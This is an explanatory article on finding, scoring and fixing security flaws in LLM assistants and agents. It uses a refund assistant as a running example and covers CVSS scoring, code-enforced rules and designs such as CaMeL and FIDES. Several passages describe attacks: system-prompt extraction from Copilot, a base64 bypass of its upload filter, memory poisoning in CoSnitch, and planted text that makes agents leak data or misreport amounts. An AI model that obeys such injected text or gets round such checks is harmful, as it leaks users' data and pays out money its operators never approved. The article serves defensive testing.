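Two of the findings were prompt injections, one direct and one indirect, that made Copilot reveal its system prompt. Another was a way around the restriction on which file types users could upload. Russell converted a forbidden file into base64, which represents data as plain text, and submitted the result as text. Copilot decoded it and analysed the file. In the last finding, Russell could run commands in the sandbox, the isolated Linux environment where Copilot executes code.

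Microsoft closed the cases, replying that the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to the security blog HackingPassion. Microsoft said publicly that a report falls outside its criteria if the issue crosses no security boundary, affects only the requesting user's own environment, or reveals only information that needs little protection. Its written rules already excluded leaks of the system prompt.

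Russell objected that Anthropic's Claude had refused the same methods, so Copilot's behaviour couldn't be an unavoidable limitation of language models. He blamed inadequate input validation. A leaked system prompt can also help an attacker by revealing which tools and filters exist. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives some support for this concern. It describes CoSnitch, an attack that Varonis reported to Microsoft in December 2025. The researchers questioned Copilot about itself and chained together flaws that exposed emails, files and calendar entries. In one step, a web page planted lasting instructions in the victim's memory store when Copilot summarised the page.

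Microsoft could reply that the flaws in that chain would exist even if Copilot never described itself, and that fixing them protects users in a way that keeping a prompt secret doesn't. This seems right for the system prompt, because if a product becomes unsafe when somebody reads its instructions, its developers were relying on those instructions for protection they should have put in code. Claude's refusals show that Microsoft could make Copilot behave better, but not that Copilot's behaviour exposed anyone.

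The file upload is harder to judge, because Russell did get past a check. That matters little if the check only keeps users from analysing files that might harm themselves, but if it protects Microsoft's servers from malicious files, getting past it is the first step of an attack that would still need a damaging file. The commands also have to be judged by what the restriction is for. A sandbox exists to run untrusted code, so running commands inside it doesn't cross a security boundary. To show that he had crossed one, Russell would have needed to reach another user's data or an internal network.

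A week after Russell's disclosure, Microsoft patched Reprompt, another attack on Copilot. Once the victim clicked a link, the attacker's server fed Copilot a series of questions, each based on the last answer. The attack could extract the victim's location, recent files and conversation history, even after the victim had closed Copilot. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the flaw didn't affect companies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot. Like two of Russell's findings, Reprompt relied on prompt injection, but it took data from someone other than the attacker. A tester who wants a vendor to act should therefore use two accounts and show that an attack from one affects the other.

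Microsoft's test works less well for an assistant that issues refunds. Its bounty excludes prompt injections that have no security impact on users other than the attacker. If a customer tricks the assistant into paying $90, the retailer loses the money but no other user is harmed. A retailer that copied Microsoft's wording into its own rules could end up refusing reports about its most obvious loss.

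### How CVE and CWE treat AI flaws

The CVE Program applies the same test to flaws in AI systems as to any others. Its rules forbid the organisations that assign CVE entries from basing that decision on the type of technology alone. The rules also encourage an entry when a flaw could do significant harm, or when people outside the supplier need to act or reassess their risks.

EchoLeak's CVE entry, CVE-2025-32711, describes it as AI command injection that discloses information over a network. Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. A flaw in the retailer's assistant would probably never get an entry, however serious it was, because no other company runs that assistant. If the flaw were in a framework that hundreds of retailers used, each of them would need to know about it.

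Vendors often decide whether to catalogue flaws in their own products. Microsoft assigns the entries for its products, so it judges whether a report about Copilot deserves a fix, a payment and an entry. Researchers can dispute the outcome, but the absence of an entry is still weak evidence that a product has no flaw.

The related Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake instead of individual flaws. Two of its classes deal with language models:

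- CWE-1427, improper neutralisation of input used for LLM prompting, covers applications that build prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish that data from the developer's instructions.
- CWE-1426, improper validation of generative AI output, covers applications that use a model's output without adequately checking that it follows the intended security, content or privacy policy.

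The refund assistant has both weaknesses. Its code puts the customer's message in the same prompt as the retailer's instructions, and it pays the amount the model returns without comparing it with the receipt. CWE-1426 is more useful to a tester because it describes a missing check that a developer can add, whereas no known way of writing a prompt fully removes the other weakness. CWE-1426 also applies without an attacker, as with the misread $84. But a CWE class only names a type of weakness, so a tester can't use it to show that a particular application is exploitable.

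### What CVSS measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), rates a flaw from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses. FIRST published version 4.0 in 2023, but version 3.1 is still common and has simpler arithmetic. FIRST stresses that the base score measures severity, not risk, because it leaves out how likely an attack is and what the affected system is worth to its owner.

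Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 under CVSS 3.1, where 9.0 and above is critical. That score is for an attack over the internet that needs no account, no unusual conditions and no action by the victim, and that causes a high loss of confidentiality and a low loss of integrity. It also depends on judging that the damage extends to something under a different security authority from the flawed component. Without that judgement, the score would be 8.2, which is rated high rather than critical.

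Vendors' severity ratings don't correspond exactly to these scores. Tripwire, a security company, used published examples to match Microsoft's ratings to scores, and estimated that Critical starts at 9.6. By that estimate, EchoLeak would be Important, one level lower, although under Microsoft's AI classification any injection that takes another user's data without a click is Critical. The score also doesn't reflect how hard a flaw is to fix. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft tried to fix EchoLeak in April and found more related problems in May.

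### Scoring a $90 refund

A good test of these scales is the prompt injection from the previous section, in which a customer writes that the system has already approved the claim. Suppose the assistant follows the injected text and the code pays $90. A tester might enter the following under CVSS 3.1.

| Input | Answer for this finding | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector: where can the attacker act from? | Anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
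| Attack complexity: does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | No | 0.77 |
| Privileges required: what access does the attacker need first? | An ordinary customer account | 0.62 |
| User interaction: must someone else do something? | No, the code pays automatically | 0.85 |
| Scope: does the damage extend to another security authority? | No, the retailer runs the assistant and the payments | Unchanged |
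| Confidentiality: what does the attacker learn? | Nothing | 0 |
| Integrity: what can the attacker change? | A limited amount, here one payment | 0.22 |
| Availability: what stops working? | Nothing | 0 |

With unchanged scope and only one kind of loss, the calculation is short:

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84

impact = 6.42 × 0.22 = 1.41

base score = 2.84 + 1.41 = 4.25, which CVSS rounds up to 4.3 (medium).

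The rating for attack complexity is debatable. The attacker can't control the randomness of the model's response, which is a reason to enter "high". That would lower the score to 3.1. But the attacker can try again, which is a reason to enter "low". With only two options, a scorer can distinguish an attack that works 70% of the time from one that works 2% of the time only by rating the first "low" and the second "high", and each scorer sets the cutoff differently.

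CVSS captures the business loss even less well. The score stays at 4.3 whether one customer uses the trick once or forty customers use it in a night and take $3,600. A tester who considers the payments serious enough could change the loss of integrity from low to high, which raises the score to 6.5, but CVSS doesn't specify a dollar threshold. Version 2 had an optional input for collateral damage, including lost revenue, but FIRST later dropped that input. In version 3.1, the retailer can still rate integrity as especially important for this system, which raises the score from 4.3 to 5.0.

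Disclosing one stranger's order would also score 4.3, because CVSS weights a limited loss of confidentiality the same as a limited loss of integrity. A tester can't sensibly score the late coat or a wrongful refusal, because CVSS's inputs describe an attacker and neither case involves one.

Microsoft's AI classification needs fewer inputs for the $90 payment:

| Input | Answer for this finding |
|---|---|
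| Type of flaw | Prompt injection |
| What the attacker obtains | A privileged action, because customers can't normally issue payments |
| On whose behalf the assistant acts | The retailer's |
| Action needed from the victim | None |
| Severity | Critical if the retailer counts as "another user", and below Important if it doesn't |

The rating depends almost entirely on one phrase, which Microsoft wrote for products where one user attacks another. The phrase fits well when an injection discloses a stranger's order, and it makes the flaw Critical, far above the medium rating from CVSS. The ratings in these rows don't depend on how much data the attacker gets. Microsoft describes its tables as guidelines, and its staff also consider how easy the flaw is to exploit, so the final rating may differ.

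Microsoft's scale separates harmful effects from embarrassing text better than CVSS does, and the question about clicks is easy to answer. Neither scale has an input for the attack's success rate or the size of the payment, so neither would help the retailer much in deciding whether to fix this flaw before a slow web page.

### Scales designed for AI

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* adapts conventional scoring to AI systems, particularly language models and cloud deployments. A 2025 draft for agents averages a flaw's CVSS score with a second score out of ten for features that can make the flaw worse, including autonomy, access to tools, memory and unpredictable behaviour. It then adjusts the average for the current threat. If the refund assistant scored 4 out of 10 for these features, the $90 finding would score (4.3 + 4) / 2 = 4.15 before the adjustment.

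Unlike CVSS, this makes the tester consider the stored case note and the automatic payment. But averaging lowers the scores of serious flaws in simple applications. A flaw that scores 9.3 under CVSS would drop to 6.65 in an assistant with 4 points, even though the assistant's simplicity doesn't reduce the harm to the victim. Unpredictability also counts as a feature of the agent, so the score still doesn't use the failure rate that the tester measured.

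*CORTEX* (2025) starts its composite score with likelihood multiplied by impact, then adds layers for regulation, technical exposure and the system's operating setting. The last layer uses simulation to estimate how bad rare outcomes might be. A retailer could use its live-test results to estimate likelihood, but it would also have to choose many other inputs, so two teams could easily score the same flaw differently.

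Vendors are also developing a severity scale for jailbreaks. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic proposed one modelled on CVSS in June 2026 and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale could make it easier to compare jailbreak reports, which most security bounties exclude. It would probably not help with the $90 refund, where the harm comes from the payment rather than the model's text.

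For its own decisions, the retailer can estimate the loss directly. In the earlier example of 200 dishonest customers a year, the assistant made between 5 and 140 wrong decisions, depending on how easily it gave in to them. At $90 each, those decisions would lose the retailer between $450 and $12,600 a year. The flaw could score 4.3 under CVSS at either end of that range. The retailer would still want a separate severity rating for disclosing a customer's order, because the harm to the customer doesn't appear in its refund budget.

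## Which changes remove the problem, and how is a fix checked?

Better instructions and further training can make a harmful response less likely. Code that enforces a rule stops the response from taking effect, even if the retailer changes models, but doesn't make it less likely. The right fix depends on the finding, as the five refund findings discussed earlier show.

| Finding | Repair | What could still go wrong |
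|---|---|---|
| The assistant calls a customer a scrounger | Instructions on tone, or a different model | It is still rude now and then |
| It invents a 90-day return period | Code copies the return period from the policy into the reply | The model contradicts it in the next sentence |
| It describes another customer's order | The database returns only the current customer's orders | Someone has filed a record under the wrong customer |
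| The payment function never checks who is calling it | The function demands proof of the caller's identity | Someone steals the assistant's credentials |
| It pays $90 to a customer who told a false story | A cap on each customer's refunds, and a photo of the damage | The customer tells a lie that nothing on file contradicts |

NVIDIA recommends similar repairs for the weaknesses its red team keeps finding. An application can determine the intended action from the model's response and choose from a fixed set of permitted functions, instead of running code the model wrote. If the browser loads images only from listed sites, an image in a response can't send data to an attacker's server.

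Instructions alone are a weak fix for anything that moves money or data. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that repeats the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results. It cut the attack success rate in AgentDojo's simulated workplace from 25.2% to 14.1%. In another of their tests, an agent explicitly told not to leak data sent secret merger plans to an attacker in all five runs. Training can do better, but the gain may not carry over to new tasks. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), attacks on a model trained to resist injection succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% on a newer benchmark with less predictable tasks.

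### Moving the refund rules into the payment service

The refund assistant's code compares $100 with a figure that the model supplies. The retailer could instead let the model choose only the decision and the item, and have the payment service look up everything else in the sales record:

```
def refund(session, item, approval=None):
    sale = sales_record(item)
    if sale.customer != session.customer:  return "refuse"
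    if sale.already_refunded:              return "refuse"
    if days_since(sale.date) > 30:         return "refuse"
    total = refunds_last_30_days(session.customer) + sale.price
    if total > 100 and not covers(approval, item, sale.price):
        return "send to clerk"
    pay(session.customer, sale.price)
```

The path to an automatic payment then changes as follows:

```
Before: message, receipt -> model -> decision, amount -> amount <= 100? -> payment
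After:  message, receipt -> model -> decision, item
        -> owner, date and running total, from the sales record -> payment
```

A tester can work out what the new service does with the problems from earlier sections.

| Case | Old code | New service |
|---|---|---|
| A $184 coat comes back two months late and the model reads $84 | Pays $84 | Refuses |
| A customer files two valid claims of $90 | Pays both | Pays one and sends the other to the clerk |
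| A tool call names another customer's order | Pays, if nothing checks the owner | Refuses |
| Text on a receipt turns a $60 claim into $95 | Pays $95 | Pays $60 |
| A customer drops a $90 kettle and says it arrived broken | Pays $90 | Pays $90 |
| The model refuses a valid claim | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |

The broken kettle is still refunded, but one customer can now take at most $100 in any 30 days, or about $1,200 a year, without a clerk's approval. To write the rule down, the retailer also has to decide the period over which refunds count towards the $100, which the policy left vague.

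If two $90 claims arrive together, the service could read a running total of zero for both and pay both, so it has to check the total and reserve the money in a single step. The reservation also prevents a second payment when the assistant retries after a timeout.

None of these changes closes the path through the case note, which ranked first on the map. To close it, the retailer could record approvals in a separate table that only a manager's login can change, and have the payment service check that table instead of the notes. A check before the payment can only block refunds, so it can't correct wrongful refusals. For those, the retailer could let customers appeal to a clerk and have someone review a sample of refusals.

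### What enforcement costs

Two groups have tested rules in code on τ²-bench, a later version of Sierra's customer-service benchmark. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules for its shop, airline and telecoms company in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved that their checker applies the rules as written. Across five small and medium-sized models, the number of forbidden calls that changed records fell from at least 33 without the checker to zero with it. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference small enough to be chance, when the checker named the broken rule, and to 68.9% when it reported only that the call had failed.

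A model-based judge still found policy breaches in 6.5% of the runs with the checker and explanations, compared with 9.7% without the checker. The judge makes mistakes, but it also covered requirements that the 45 rules left out. A proof that the checker follows its rules doesn't show that they cover the whole policy, so someone who knows the business has to read the rules.

Palumbo and colleagues tested stronger models and found that enforcement can help agents complete tasks, since an agent that learns why a call failed can often correct it. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all four runs on 62% of airline tasks with enforcement and 34% without. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 76% to 68% with enforcement. On retail tasks, the average gain was under three percentage points.

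The permissions behind the rules can reduce an agent's usefulness far more than the checking does. In a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let agents read records but not change them. Direct attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time instead of 57.9%, but completion of legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because many of those tasks required a change.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

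Rules about payments don't help much when an agent has dozens of tools and untrusted text can influence which one it uses. Some designs therefore keep that text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions.

CaMeL, published in 2025, splits the work between two models. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the week's refunds and email the summary to her manager. A planning model sees the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the refund records. It writes a short program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the result to the manager. Ordinary software runs the program. A second, quarantined model reads the records and writes the summary, but can't use any tools. If a record contains an instruction to email an outsider, the planning model never sees it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the injected text can change only the value of a variable,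 in this case the summary. CaMeL also tags each value with its origin and the people allowed to read it, so a policy can block an email that would send private data to the wrong person.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's version, FIDES. Its planner chooses one step at a time, so it can handle some tasks where the next action depends on what a document contains. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. It hides untrusted text from the planner in variables, and the planner can query a quarantined model for a narrow answer, such as whether an email requests a meeting. If untrusted text enters the planner's context, a policy check blocks any consequential action that follows.

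These designs stop nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but agents complete fewer ordinary tasks.

| Tested by | Defence | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | None | 152 | 82% |
| Costa and colleagues | FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 52% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL, adapted to the test | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Repeating the user's request | 14.1% | 83.7% |
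| Palumbo and colleagues | The same, plus FIDES's policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | The same, plus rules on each action and its arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The first two completion rates are averages over AgentDojo's four environments, weighted by the number of tasks in each. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a competing defence, and Palumbo and colleagues ran FIDES's policy on AgentDojo's standard agent instead of Microsoft's planner, so neither is a straightforward replication. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use, an advantage that a company wouldn't have. They also removed some successful attacks from the count by hand, including ones that altered a text without changing the agent's actions.

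In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), the CaMeL defence reduced success on industrial maintenance tasks shared among several agents. The drop averaged 21.6 percentage points across five models, but was 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. CaMeL also uses more computing. *CapLite* (2026), which proposes a less compute-intensive alternative for small models, reports 93,700 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task with CaMeL and 28,000 with no defence.

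Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes data to another. In their example, one CaMeL agent fetched job applicants' details from a database and gave a summary to a second CaMeL agent to send to a colleague. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database. The second agent treated everything it received as its user's request, including the planted text, and emailed the details to the attacker as well. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. When the researchers made agents pass data separately from instructions, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%. The refund assistant's case note also passes from one model to another, so the second model should receive it as data, labeled with its source.

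CaMeL and FIDES also assume the user is trustworthy, but at the refund desk the user is the customer, who may be lying. The retailer would have to treat "decide this claim" as the trusted request and the customer's message as untrusted data. The resulting plan would be the same for every claim and look much like the assistant's existing code, so the designs would add little to the present assistant. They could help a version that chose its own tools.

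### False data in a sound plan

An attacker who can't change the plan may still change the data it uses. *PlanGuard* (2026), which presents a related defence, gives the example request "Pay the bill in the email". The planner can include a payment in the plan, but only the email contains the amount. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes planted text that makes an agent report a $500 invoice as $50. Every tool call in that run would still be the expected one. Costa and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest a stricter policy that also requires a call's arguments to be trustworthy.

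The new payment service follows such a policy when it takes the price from the sales record. That works only because the retailer has its own record of the price. A company could check a supplier's bill by comparing the amount with the purchase order and the account number with the one on file, but it might have nothing to compare with a new supplier's first bill.

False data can also affect which branch of a plan runs. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program for operating a web browser, with a branch for closing cookie notices. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can get the agent to click through to a malicious site without adding a step to the plan. At the refund desk, the model's choice between "approve" and "refuse" is the same kind of branch, and a convincing story can influence it.

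### What a clerk needs to see

When code can't decide whether to allow an action, a company often asks a person. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the approval screen matters. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor, and nothing about the recipient or the file name looks wrong.

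Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the user's original restriction and a full log of events approved 32.5%. A quarter of the volunteers used a screen that rearranged the facts in the log to state the combined effect of the steps, and they approved 24.2%. They also approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests than people with the short description, 85.8% instead of 91.7%, and took about twice as long. The evidence for showing people the facts is much stronger than the evidence for rearranging them. The difference between the rearranged screen and the log could be chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more.

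Hossain and colleagues recommend that an approval screen quote the original restriction, show the exact action, state its overall consequence and link each claim to the evidence. For a $240 refund, the clerk's screen might read: "This customer has received $170 in the last 30 days. The sale was 26 days ago. The customer says the zip broke; there is no photo." The refund total and sale date should come from the retailer's records, and the screen should present the broken zip as the customer's claim. The clerk's approval should cover only that item and that price, and the payment service should accept the approval only once. Otherwise a customer could change the claim after the clerk approves it.

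### Approval fatigue

Even a good approval screen depends on the user reading it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably safe, and Anthropic was using it to promote a mode in which software checks the commands instead. In a more direct test, which the software website Hyrax attributes to Anthropic, testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that people review one large decision more carefully than many small ones.

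Tired users also turn the check off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval request didn't explain what the command would do.

Sending more claims to a clerk may therefore not reduce the number of bad claims paid. Suppose four bad claims arrive each day, two above $100 and two between $50 and $100. With the limit at $100, the clerk sees 40 claims a day and catches 80% of the bad ones among them. The retailer pays 2.4 bad claims a day on average, the two the clerk never sees and 0.4 that the clerk misses. With the limit at $50, the clerk sees 200 claims, including all four bad ones. If the catch rate then drops to 40%, the retailer still pays 2.4 bad claims a day, and honest customers wait longer.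 These numbers are invented, but a retailer can measure its own catch rate by planting false recommendations in the queue before and after it changes the limit.

### Retesting the repair

Testers should turn each confirmed failure into a repeatable test case. They save the starting records, the customer's message, the receipt, the policy page, the permissions and the expected end state, along with the model version and how often the case failed. They keep the case in the test suite after the repair, because a later change can bring the failure back.

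A substitution test can check a fix made in code. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports such tests using the malicious tool calls from AgentDojo's attacks. For the new payment service, the tester would submit each of these claims once: one for exactly $100, one for $100.01, a second claim that takes the total past $100, one for another customer's item, and one for a sale from 31 days ago. A test of two simultaneous claims needs many runs because the outcome depends on timing.

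A repair that only lowers the failure rate needs far more testing. Suppose the assistant wrongly approved 3 of 300 late returns under the old prompt and none of 300 under a new one. If the new prompt made no difference, all three failures would occur under the old prompt about one time in eight. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 4,700 independent runs of each prompt. A fall from 20% to 10% takes about 200. The tester should also write variations of the case that the developers haven't seen, since an assistant whose prompt mentions the late coat may still approve late boots.

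Honest claims belong in the suite too, because a repair may block them. The choice of tests to rerun depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| Model or its settings | All live tests |
| System prompt | All live tests, including honest claims |
| Policy page or other documents | Live tests, and a comparison between the new wording and the rules in code |
| Tools | The map, substitution tests of the new tool, and live tests |
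| Permissions | Substitution tests under each kind of account |
| Payment code | Substitution tests, and a short live run |

The policy page is easy to overlook. If the retailer extends its return period to 45 days on the page but leaves the limit at 30 days in the code, the payment service will refuse valid claims even though the model's replies state that the customers qualify.

In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, Nancy Wang of the security company 1Password recommends that any change to the model, prompt or agent's configuration start the attack tests automatically, and that people investigate only the meaningful differences. OWASP AI Exchange also advises running tests regularly. Scheduled runs can catch unannounced changes, such as a policy page losing its table of exclusions, if the test environment fetches a fresh copy of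 the page each time.
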